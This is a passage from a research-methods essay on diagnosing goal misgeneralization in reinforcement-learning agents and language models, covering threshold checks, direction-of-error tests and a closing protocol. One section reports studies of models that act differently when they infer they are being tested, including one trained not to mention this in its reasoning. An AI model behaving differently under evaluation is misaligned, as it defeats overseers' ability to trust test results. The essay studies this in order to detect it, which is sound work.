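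Some thresholds are real. The smallest models always failed the addition test, and high-scoring runs appeared abruptly once models had three layers or, in a separate series, a certain minimum width. But successful runs became the majority only at larger sizes, so an experimenter with one run per size could easily have misplaced the threshold.

Zhao and colleagues also varied the training data, which is closer to varying α. They made 80 copies of a language model with about 500 million parameters, reset the last attention layer and output layer of each to different random values, and trained the copies on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 5% of the data, most copies scored close to zero. At 10%, one group stayed near zero while another scored at least 25%, the level of random guessing. Above 20%, all 80 scored around that level or better. The copies near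 zero had failed to answer in the required format, so the split was in the copies' skills rather than their goals.

In their second data experiment, on competing rules, they repeated the grammar task from Qin and colleagues with 80 seeds per mixture. Average accuracy on questions that separated the rules jumped from near 0% to 80% when 10% of the statements to be copied were of the kind that favors the correct rule. But at that mixture, individual runs scored either about 0% or between 80% and 100%. Even when all the statements were of that kind, some runs learned the shortcut.

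Such results are easier to read as two curves, one for the fraction of runs that succeed and one for the average score of those runs. In a counting task, Zhao and colleagues found that average accuracy across all runs first fell and then rose as models got wider. The fraction of successful runs followed the same pattern, but the average accuracy of those runs improved throughout.

### 4. Plot single levels

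Averaging over levels can make many abrupt failures look like a gradual decline, as in Model C when each level had its own breaking point. To detect this, an experimenter can plot one line per maze and test each position repeatedly. In 20 episodes at one position, a mouse with a fixed breaking point succeeds either every time or never, while a mouse with a 50% chance of success succeeds between 6 and 14 times in about 96% of tests. Repetition helps only if the agent samples its actions from its policy. If it always takes its most probable action in an unchanging maze, every episode will be identical, and the experimenter has to read the action probabilities instead.

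Aligning the mazes at the point where each one first fails and then averaging them can create a false threshold. Suppose an agent succeeds 80% of the time at every distance and is tested with one episode per distance. After alignment, its success rate is 100% before the first failure and 0% at it, purely because the experimenter defined that point as the first failure. The rate then returns to 80%, whereas an agent that had really reached its breaking point would stay at zero. Using half of the episodes to find each breaking point and plotting the other half removes the problem.

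### 5. Replace all-or-nothing success

Pass-or-fail scoring can make steady change look sudden. In the corridor models, success dropped abruptly at a certain displacement, while the distance by which the agent missed grew linearly. Schaeffer and colleagues give a similar explanation for many abilities that seem to appear suddenly in language models.

Their argument concerns answers made of several *tokens*, the words or pieces of words that a model produces one at a time. Suppose a model's average error per token, measured as cross-entropy, falls smoothly with its number of parameters N as (N/c)^a, where c is positive and a is negative. The steps are then:

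- The probability of getting one token right is p = exp(−(N/c)^a), which rises smoothly with N.
- If errors are independent, the probability of getting all K tokens right is p^K.
- The expected number of wrong tokens is about K·(1 − p).

The same arithmetic applies to a mouse that must choose correctly at ten junctions to reach the cheese and can't recover from a mistake.

| Chance of a correct choice at each junction | Expected wrong choices out of ten | Chance of reaching the cheese |
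|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.6 | 4 | 0.6% |
| 0.7 | 3 | 2.8% |
| 0.8 | 2 | 10.7% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 34.9% |
| 1.0 | 0 | 100% |

The number of wrong choices falls by one per row, but most of the improvement in success comes in the last row. In the real mazes, a mouse often has time to turn back, so the distortion should be smaller.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the explanation on arithmetic problems with the GPT-3 family of models. On problems with four- or five-digit answers, performance rose sharply with model size when they counted only fully correct answers, but smoothly when they counted the edits needed to correct the same answers. Adding more test problems also showed that even the smaller models did better than chance, although a short test could have scored them at zero.

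They then examined BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks. More than 92% of the claimed sudden abilities appeared under just two measures, an exact match with the correct answer and a multiple-choice grade of 0 or 1. They also produced a sudden ability on purpose. They trained networks to compress and reconstruct images, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew, but the number of images with an error below a chosen cutoff jumped. That cutoff is the same kind of rule as counting a mouse as successful only if it stops within reach of the cheese.

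Schaeffer and colleagues also warn that some BIG-Bench curves will probably look abrupt by chance, because the benchmark contains at least 220 tasks, about 40 measures per task and results from about ten model families. An experimenter who tries several games, proxies and measures should report all the curves, including the gentle ones.

Evidence that a pass mark can make gradual gains look sudden doesn't rule out sudden gains in language models' abilities, and later work found changes that a pass mark can't explain. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked two question-answering benchmarks using accuracy, the probability given to the correct answer, and the Brier score, which is the squared error of the predicted probabilities. All three began to improve once the model's pretraining loss fell below a certain point. The paper plots performance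 against loss instead of model size, so its result doesn't directly contradict smooth curves plotted against size.

Zhao and colleagues checked whether their two groups of runs would merge under a continuous measure. For addition, they averaged the loss on the worst token in each answer, and the runs still formed two groups. In the multiple-choice experiment with 10% questions, the distribution of losses also had two peaks. Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far a set of scores is from the closest single-peaked distribution, gave p < 0.001. At 5% questions, the runs formed groups in loss that didn't show up in accuracy, because accuracy was near zero in all of them.

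*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes an experiment in which Gu and colleagues mixed invented biographies into a large collection of web text. How well the model learned the biographical facts changed sharply at a certain mixing ratio, and the change remained when they measured it by validation loss. Of these replies, this is the closest to a real threshold in α, but it concerns memorized facts, not goals.

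An abrupt change that appears in several different measures at once is stronger evidence of a real threshold than a change in any one of them. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes that coincided in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary. Applying a pass mark to one measure would not produce simultaneous changes in the others.

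A continuous measure can also hide a sudden failure. The path score for the maze-solving network averaged over every step, so a near-certain wrong turn at one junction barely lowered it. The measure has to vary smoothly and still capture the decision of interest. In displacement tests, the mouse's final position does both, because it distinguishes a steadily growing miss from a switch between targets, as in the corridor models.

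### 6. Fit the width

Two people can look at the same curve and disagree about whether it contains a threshold. Fitting three simple curves makes the question more precise:

- A straight line, y = a + b·x, means steady change.
- A change-point, y = A below some value m and B above it, means a sudden switch.
- A logistic curve, y = A + (B − A)/(1 + exp(−(x − m)/s)), means a change centered on m, with a width set by s.

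A useful definition of width is the distance over which the logistic curve goes from 10% to 90% of its total change. This equals 2·ln(9)·s, or about 4.4·s.

The logistic curve will nearly always fit best on the data used for the fit, because it approaches a change-point when s is very small and can approximate a straight line when s is very large. The experimenter should therefore compare the three curves on data left out of the fit. Whole runs or whole mazes should be left out, because episodes from one run resemble each other and would make the test too easy if some were used for the fit. Leaving out some values of x as well tests whether each curve predicts what happens between the values used for the fit.

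The range of widths consistent with the data is more informative than the best-fitting curve. Suppose success is 0.95 at displacements of 0, 2 and 4 and 0.05 at 6, 8 and 10, with 256 levels at each displacement. A change-point at 5 fits perfectly, but a logistic curve centered on 5 with a width of 1.2 also passes within two standard errors of every point. The experimenter should report a width between 0 and about 1.2, or test a displacement of 5, where that logistic curve predicts 0.5 and a change-point predicts 0.95 or 0.05.

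When several runs contribute to the curve, resampling can estimate the uncertainty in its width. The experimenter draws whole runs at random with replacement, refits the curve, repeats this about 1,000 times, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the widths. With three runs per point, only ten different samples are possible, compared with 6,435 for eight runs, so the range would be unreliable.

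If the runs form two groups, one curve through all the scores describes neither group. It makes more sense to fit the fraction of runs in the high group and, separately, the scores within that group. The experimenter should also decide in advance how narrow a change must be to count as a threshold, for example a width below a tenth of the tested range on both scales.

Mini and colleagues came closest to this check. They tested their logistic regression on mazes left out of the fit, but compared it with a baseline that always predicts success, not with a straight-line or change-point model.

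### The published coin and maze curves

Three published curves plot performance against a property of the training levels. Two come from Langosco and colleagues, who varied the share of CoinRun levels with a randomly placed coin in one and the size of the region where cheese could appear in the other. For the third, Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of distinguishing levels in their mazes. The last column covers ordinary training in the corner maze.

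| Check | CoinRun, training share | Maze, region size | Corner maze, training share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Points inside the gap | Failed: none between 0% and 1% | Probably passed: sizes from 1 to 16, in whole numbers | Failed: none between about 3% and 10% |
| 2. Both scales | Failed: one scale | Failed: one scale | Failed: logarithmic only |
| 3. Every run | Not reported | Not reported | Failed: mean and standard error of eight runs |
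| 4. Single levels | Not reported | Not reported | Partly passed: a map of one maze for one run |
| 5. Continuous measure | Failed: counts of outcomes | Failed: no continuous measure | Failed: return is nearly all-or-nothing |
| 6. Width with uncertainty | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

Return in the corner maze is nearly all-or-nothing because a mouse earns at least 0.88 if it reaches the cheese within the 128-step limit and 0 otherwise.

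A threshold may still exist when a check fails. The experiments tested whether more varied training improves generalization, which can be judged from the curves without knowing the exact width of the transition. The corner-maze curve supports the claim that ordinary training becomes reliable somewhere between 3% and 10%, but not the stronger claim that most of the change happens within a narrow part of that range.

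Some of the missing evidence would take almost no work to produce. Plotting every run and drawing both scales would require only the scores from the original experiments. Recording where each agent stops would mean running the trained agents again, but not training new ones. Filling the gap in CoinRun would take much longer: four shares below 1%, with eight seeds each and 30 hours per run, would take 960 hours on a single graphics processor.

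## Inferring the kind of goal from the evidence

A threshold that passes all six checks is a real feature of the system's behavior. It is evidence of a proxy goal only if proxy goals produce thresholds more often than imprecise goals do. Bayes' rule gives the size of the update:

odds after the test = odds before the test × P(result | proxy goal) / P(result | imprecise goal).

Nobody has measured these two probabilities, so these numbers are invented. Suppose 80% of systems with proxy goals show a threshold as the target moves, and 50% of systems with imprecise goals do. An experimenter who starts with even odds of a proxy goal multiplies them by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 after seeing a threshold, which raises the probability from 50% to 62%. After seeing a gradual curve instead, the experimenter multiplies the odds by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, which lowers the probability from 50% to 29%.

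The 50% figure limits how strongly a threshold can support the conclusion that a system has a proxy goal. Even if every proxy system produced a threshold, observing one would only double the odds of a proxy goal, raising the probability to 67%. The 50% figure may also be too low, because in the corridor models a slight pull toward the old position reduced success as sharply as a pure proxy did.

The experimenter's initial estimate of the chance of a proxy goal can easily matter more than the shape of the curve. If that estimate had been 20%, observing a threshold would raise it only to 29%. A higher initial estimate is reasonable if no training level distinguishes the proxy from the intended goal, because the reward then gives no evidence against the proxy. It is also reasonable if the proxy is simpler. A forum post, *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, suggests that "go to the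 end of the level" takes fewer network parameters to specify than "pick up the coin and go to the end", so more possible networks would have the simpler goal. The post offers this as an intuition and reports no experiment.

The calculation also assumes that the system has either a proxy goal or an imprecise goal, and no other problem. Suppose the experimenter gives equal starting probabilities to a proxy goal, an imprecise goal and a loss of skill, and 80% of systems that lose skill also show a threshold. If the experimenter then sees a threshold, the probabilities become 38% for a proxy goal, 24% for an imprecise goal and 38% for a loss of skill. The experimenter has learned almost nothing about whether the system is pursuing a wrong goal or has lost skill.

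### Other causes of the same curve

A system with two goals can switch between them suddenly or gradually, depending on how random its choices are. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) shows one way a system could acquire several goals. The researchers trained 108 agents to reach an object of a certain color and shape in a maze, then trained most of them on another object. They tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 episodes per pair, and recorded which object it reached first, if either. After the second stage of training, agents still valued features of the first object, even when the second object lacked those features.

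As in Model C, the stopping places of individual episodes would expose competing goals, because they would cluster at the two targets.

An agent's policy might depend on context, so that it pursues the cheese in small mazes and the corner in large ones. Because the cheese can be far away only in a large maze, success would fall with distance even if distance itself had no effect. The decline could be sudden or gradual, depending on how maze size varied with distance. An experimenter can test for this by holding the distance fixed and changing the maze size.

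Choices between pairs of objects provide another check. Brown and Young gave each object a score and modeled the chance that an agent chooses A over B as 1/(1 + exp(score of B − score of A)). Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in 89.73% of the rest. If an agent chooses A over B 80% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, the model implies it will choose A over C 94% of the time. If it chose A over C only about 50% of the time, that would mean an object's value depends on what else is in the maze. Brown and Young trained each agent with only one seed, so their results don't show how much preferences vary between runs.

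Context effects are also easy to find by mistake. Peli, one of the researchers who studied the maze-solving network, reanalyzed four maze properties that had seemed to predict whether the mouse would go for the cheese, and found that one was a statistical artifact.

**Failure to perceive the moved target.** Success will drop suddenly if the target disappears from the agent's input at a certain distance, and gradually if it becomes harder to detect. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found a problem of this kind in the experiment with the yellow gem and the red line. The game shrank each image from 512 × 512 to 64 × 64 pixels before the agent received it, which made lines invisible about half the time and gems about 20% of the time.

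If those chances are independent, the gem is the only visible object in 40% of tests and the line is the only one in 10%. An agent with no preference that goes to whatever it can see would then reach the gem first in about 65% of tests. Langosco and colleagues reported 89%, so visibility probably doesn't explain the whole preference. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek redrew the objects so that both stayed visible, the first agent they trained still preferred the yellow gem.

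Further tests showed that "yellow thing", though a plausible description of the proxy, did not predict what many agents would do. The researchers trained 100 agents that differed only in random seed. Most preferred the yellow gem to a red line, but many preferred a green line to the yellow gem. The agents receive separate red, green and blue images, and yellow appears in both the red and the green. They had apparently learned to detect the goal through one color channel, and the choice of channel was arbitrary.

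Behavior alone can't always distinguish an agent that fails to perceive the target from one with a pure proxy goal, because neither responds to the target. The experimenter should first look at the exact image the agent receives. If the target is visible in it, a small classifier trained on the network's internal activity can test whether that activity encodes the target's position.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) used such classifiers on GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model from OpenAI. They gave the model a grid written as text and told it to reach a goal square. The classifiers reconstructed the grid from the model's activity with about 70% accuracy. On average, 57.9% of the model's wrong moves would have been right on the reconstructed grid, so many of its errors may have come from representing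 the grid inaccurately rather than pursuing the goal weakly. Some of these matches must be due to chance, because two of the four possible moves are often equally good. The model also got its goal from the prompt, so the experiment tests the method and not a goal learned in training.

A high proxy return rules out most losses of competence, and the time an agent takes can also show whether it has lost competence. In Ramanauskas and Şimşek's simplified maze, a trained agent took about 4 steps to reach an object and a random one took about 96. They plotted each agent's preference against its average episode length. When one object was a blue line, some agents became much slower. An agent that takes 90 steps to reach the gem is probably wandering, even if it reaches the gem first in most levels.

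A system might behave differently because it recognizes that training is over and it is being tested. The change would be abrupt if the test became obvious at a certain degree of shift, or gradual if larger shifts made detection more likely. This explanation matters mainly for language models, and the evidence for it is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that Schoen and colleagues changed how often models took covert actions by adding or removing reasoning about being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff in which stated awareness of a test had little effect on behavior. It also cites Aranguri and Bloom, who found that such awareness made one model refuse more requests.

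The experimenter can expose this cause by changing only the cues that reveal a test, while keeping the task and the displacement the same. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) collected records of a coding model's real use, which can be compared with test records to help separate suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the test environment. Asking the model whether it suspects a test isn't enough. The model in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* behaves differently when it infers a test, but its training suppressed any mention of this in its reasoning.

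### The direction of the error

The best single test is to record where the agent goes when it misses the intended target. An agent with a proxy goal goes to one place that the experimenter can predict, while an agent with an imprecise goal usually stops at scattered points around the target.

Suppose 90% of systems with proxy goals and 10% of those with imprecise goals repeatedly end up at the named place. These numbers are also invented, but it is realistic to treat this pattern as stronger evidence than the threshold, because it follows much more directly from having a proxy goal. Observing it would change even odds of a proxy goal to nine to one, or a 90% probability. Adding the threshold from the earlier example would raise the probability to only 94%, assuming the two results were independent for each kind of goal. They usually won't be fully independent if they come from the same episodes.

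A simple measure is the fraction of the way from the intended target to the suspected proxy at which the agent stops. It is 0 at the target, 1 at the proxy and negative on the far side of the target. The corridor models give these results:

| Kind of goal | Fraction in single episodes | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Pure proxy | Always near 1 | 1 |
| Slight pull toward the proxy (w = 0.2) | Always near 0.2 | 0.2 |
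| Unbiased error | Scattered on both sides of 0 | 0 |
| Competing goals, with the proxy chosen one time in five | Near 0 or near 1 | 0.2 |

The second and fourth agents have the same average, so the experimenter needs to plot every episode to tell them apart. The second agent also shows that an imprecise goal can cause errors in a consistent direction. If an agent misses in the direction of the proxy, that is therefore much weaker evidence that it is pursuing the proxy than if it stops there.

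The edge of the maze can create a false direction in the mouse's errors. If the cheese is in the bottom-left corner, the mouse can miss only upward or to the right, so even random errors will look like a pull toward the top right. Putting the cheese near the middle avoids this.

The second is the number of moves that lead toward the proxy by chance. Arghal and colleagues put a key in some grids that had no door to open. Of the moves that weren't efficient steps toward the model's goal, 75% went toward the key. Chance alone could produce about 50%, because on an open grid two of the four possible moves usually reduce the distance to any given square. An experimenter can measure this baseline by counting the moves toward a control square that is as far from the target as the proxy is but had no special role in training.

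Arghal and colleagues got a clearer result in grids with two equally short routes, one of which passed a useless key. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of these runs. They suggest it may have learned in training to associate keys with progress in games.

### Moving the targets apart

The direction of error is easiest to see when the two targets are on opposite sides of the agent. Suppose the agent starts at 0, the intended target is at 10 and the suspected proxy is at −10. A pure proxy agent stops at −10, an agent with a slight pull of 0.2 toward the proxy stops at 6, and one with unbiased error stops around 10. An agent with competing goals stops near 10 in some episodes and near −10 in others.

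Putting the targets on opposite sides of a corridor also prevents accidental pickups. Ramanauskas and Şimşek counted 80% as a full preference for an object, because agents on their way to one object stepped on the other about 20% of the time even when it was invisible. In the corridor, a full preference would be close to 100%.

CoinRun would need new levels for this test, because the character always starts at the left. According to a footnote in *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, "always travel to the right" and "go to the end of the level" might lead to different behavior if the agent started somewhere else or the end of the level wasn't at the right. Mirroring a level would separate these two goals by putting the end at the left. Mirroring should not affect an agent that has the intended goal and can navigate equally well in every direction. Arghal and colleagues mirrored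 and rotated their grids and found no significant change in the language model's performance.

Hiding the intended target is another useful test. An agent with a pure proxy goal should behave as before, while an agent with an imprecise goal has nothing left to aim at. The experimenter can also move or remove the suspected proxy. If the agent follows it to several new places, the experimenter has probably identified the proxy correctly. If the agent keeps going to the old place, the proxy is a location or direction rather than the object that was there.

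Langosco and colleagues ran this kind of test on the CoinRun levels where the agent could run through the end wall. All 114 times the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. If its true probability of doing this were below about 97%, the chance of seeing it all 114 times would be less than 5%. The agent's proxy goal was therefore to move right rather than to reach the wall.

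The agent's value estimates suggested a different target. Its training method uses an *actor*, which chooses actions, and a *critic*, which estimates how much reward will follow. In the typical episode that Langosco and colleagues plot, the critic's estimate was highest when the character was just to the left of the wall, where the coin had been in training, but the actor moved on anyway. In a separate test on 950 images, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them.

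An experimenter who looked only at the critic would have concluded that the agent's goal was to reach the wall. The actor and critic share most of their network, so a value estimate can be a poor guide to a policy's goal even when both come from the same system. However, the permeable wall test only distinguishes between two proxies, and doesn't establish that moving right is a goal rather than a habit. Levels in which the character must first go left to get farther right would test that better.

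Edits to the network's activations are also hard to interpret. Mini and colleagues could often make the mouse go to a chosen part of the maze by raising one of 32,768 activations. The edited channel tracks the cheese, but it might represent where the network locates the cheese rather than how strongly the cheese attracts the mouse. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* suggests that the mouse's errors may come from specific channels that stop working properly in unfamiliar mazes. If a faulty channel represented distant cheese as being in the corner, the mouse would run to the corner while still pursuing the intended goal. The direction test would wrongly count this as a proxy goal, so the check on perception has to come first.

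### Agents and devices

The calculation that Langosco and colleagues used to distinguish the pursuit of a goal from a fixed routine comes from Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, who compare two explanations of a system's path. In one, the system is a *device* that follows a fixed rule for reacting to its surroundings, such as turning when there is a wall ahead. In the other, it is an *agent* that takes the best action for some goal, apart from occasional mistakes. The calculation has four steps:

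- For each candidate goal R, calculate the probability p(τ | R) that an agent with that goal would take the path τ.
- Average these probabilities over all the candidates, weighted by how plausible each one was beforehand. This gives p_agent(τ).
- Do the same for all the possible reaction rules to get p_device(τ).
- With even starting odds, the probability that the system is an agent is p_agent(τ) / (p_agent(τ) + p_device(τ)).

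Langosco and colleagues tested this on four types of path in a 20-by-20 grid. They generated the paths by rule rather than taking them from trained networks. In the table, a lower −log p means the explanation fits better.

| Type of path | −log p_agent | −log p_device | Probability of being an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal in its training position | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal misgeneralization | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
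| Capability failure | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Correct goal in a new position | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The method distinguishes incompetence from the pursuit of a goal, but not the wrong goal from the right one, since both get 0.9999. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) likewise distinguishes which goal a system is optimizing from the extent to which it is optimizing any goal.

The posterior over rewards is what identifies the goal. It is proportional to p(τ | R) times the prior probability of R, so a goal becomes more probable when it explains the path better than its rivals. Suppose there are four possible moves and exactly one best move at each step. Orseau and colleagues average over all possible rates of mistakes, which for a path of T steps with k best moves gives

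p(τ | R) = 1 / ((T + 1) · C(T, k) · 3^(T−k)),

where C(T, k) is the number of ways to choose k steps out of T. Take a path of ten steps to the corner, and suppose that the first four are also the best moves toward the cheese. The probability of the path is 1/11 if the goal is the corner and about 1 in 1.7 million if the goal is the cheese. Even starting odds become about 153,000 to 1 in favor of the corner. A single path can therefore be very strong evidence, provided that the right goal is among the candidates.

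That condition makes it hard to tell proxy goals from imprecise ones. The candidates in the grid test were every accessible square plus the intended goal, wherever it was in that episode. None represented an imprecise goal. If a mouse headed straight for the cheese and stopped one square short, every step would have been the best move toward the cheese, so the calculation would favor the intended goal. An experimenter would have to add candidates such as "stop 80% of the way from the old position to the cheese".

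Competing goals can also look like incompetence. Orseau and colleagues tested a path that headed for one colored balloon and then turned toward another. Its −log p was 64.5 for a device and 92.1 for an agent with one fixed goal, so the device explanation fit much better. When they allowed the agent to switch goals, its figure fell to 30.3 and the agent explanation fit better. Langosco and colleagues didn't allow switching, so their version of the test could count a mouse that changes direction halfway as a capability failure.

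Besides the computation required in large environments, Langosco and colleagues name two limits. It is generally hard to define a useful prior over goals, and some systems, such as groups of agents, don't fit naturally into either category. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) notes that Orseau and colleagues tested the method only in small gridworlds. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) adds that the definition of goal misgeneralization requires low reward but doesn't formally specify what counts as low.

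*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, either from behavior or from a system's internals. Orseau and colleagues partly agree, since they describe their probability as subjective and dependent on the observer's background knowledge. This subjectivity matters less in an experiment with two named candidate goals, because the experimenter only needs to know which goal better predicts where the agent will go in levels that weren't used to choose between them.

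### A protocol

1. Name the intended target, the suspected proxy and a control place. Before testing, write down how likely each result would be under each kind of goal.
2. Check that the target is visible in the agent's actual input and that a classifier can find its position in the network's activity.
3. Check that the agent still reaches some target efficiently in the new levels.
4. Move the intended target by degrees, in several directions and wall layouts. Record every stopping place, and apply the statistical checks to the curve.
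5. Compare stops at the proxy with stops at the control place.
6. Put the two targets on opposite sides of the agent, then hide the intended target, then move the proxy.
7. Hold the displacement fixed and vary the context, including any cues that reveal a test.
8. Repeat everything with new seeds and classify each run separately. Among 512 agents that Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained with different seeds, only one was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line.
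9. Update the odds, counting results from the same episodes as one piece of evidence unless there is a reason to treat them as independent.

| Pattern of results | Conclusion it permits |
|---|---|
| A threshold or a gradual curve, with no record of where the agent stopped | A small change in the odds |
| Stops at the proxy in almost every level, follows it when it moves, and behaves the same with the target hidden | A proxy goal, with the proxy correctly named |
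| Stops scattered evenly around the target | An imprecise goal with unbiased error |
| Stops a steady fraction of the way toward the proxy | An imprecise goal with a bias toward the proxy |
| Stops at the target in some episodes and at the proxy in others | Competing goals, or a policy that depends on context if a feature of the level predicts the choice |
| Efficient travel to an unexpected place | Possibly a proxy that nobody has named, which needs its own tests |
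| Slow or aimless movement | Loss of competence, with no conclusion about the goal |
| No sign that the network registers the target's position | A possible failure of perception, with no conclusion about the goal |
| Different behavior at the same displacement when only the test cues change | Recognition of the test, so the curve may not predict behavior in real use |
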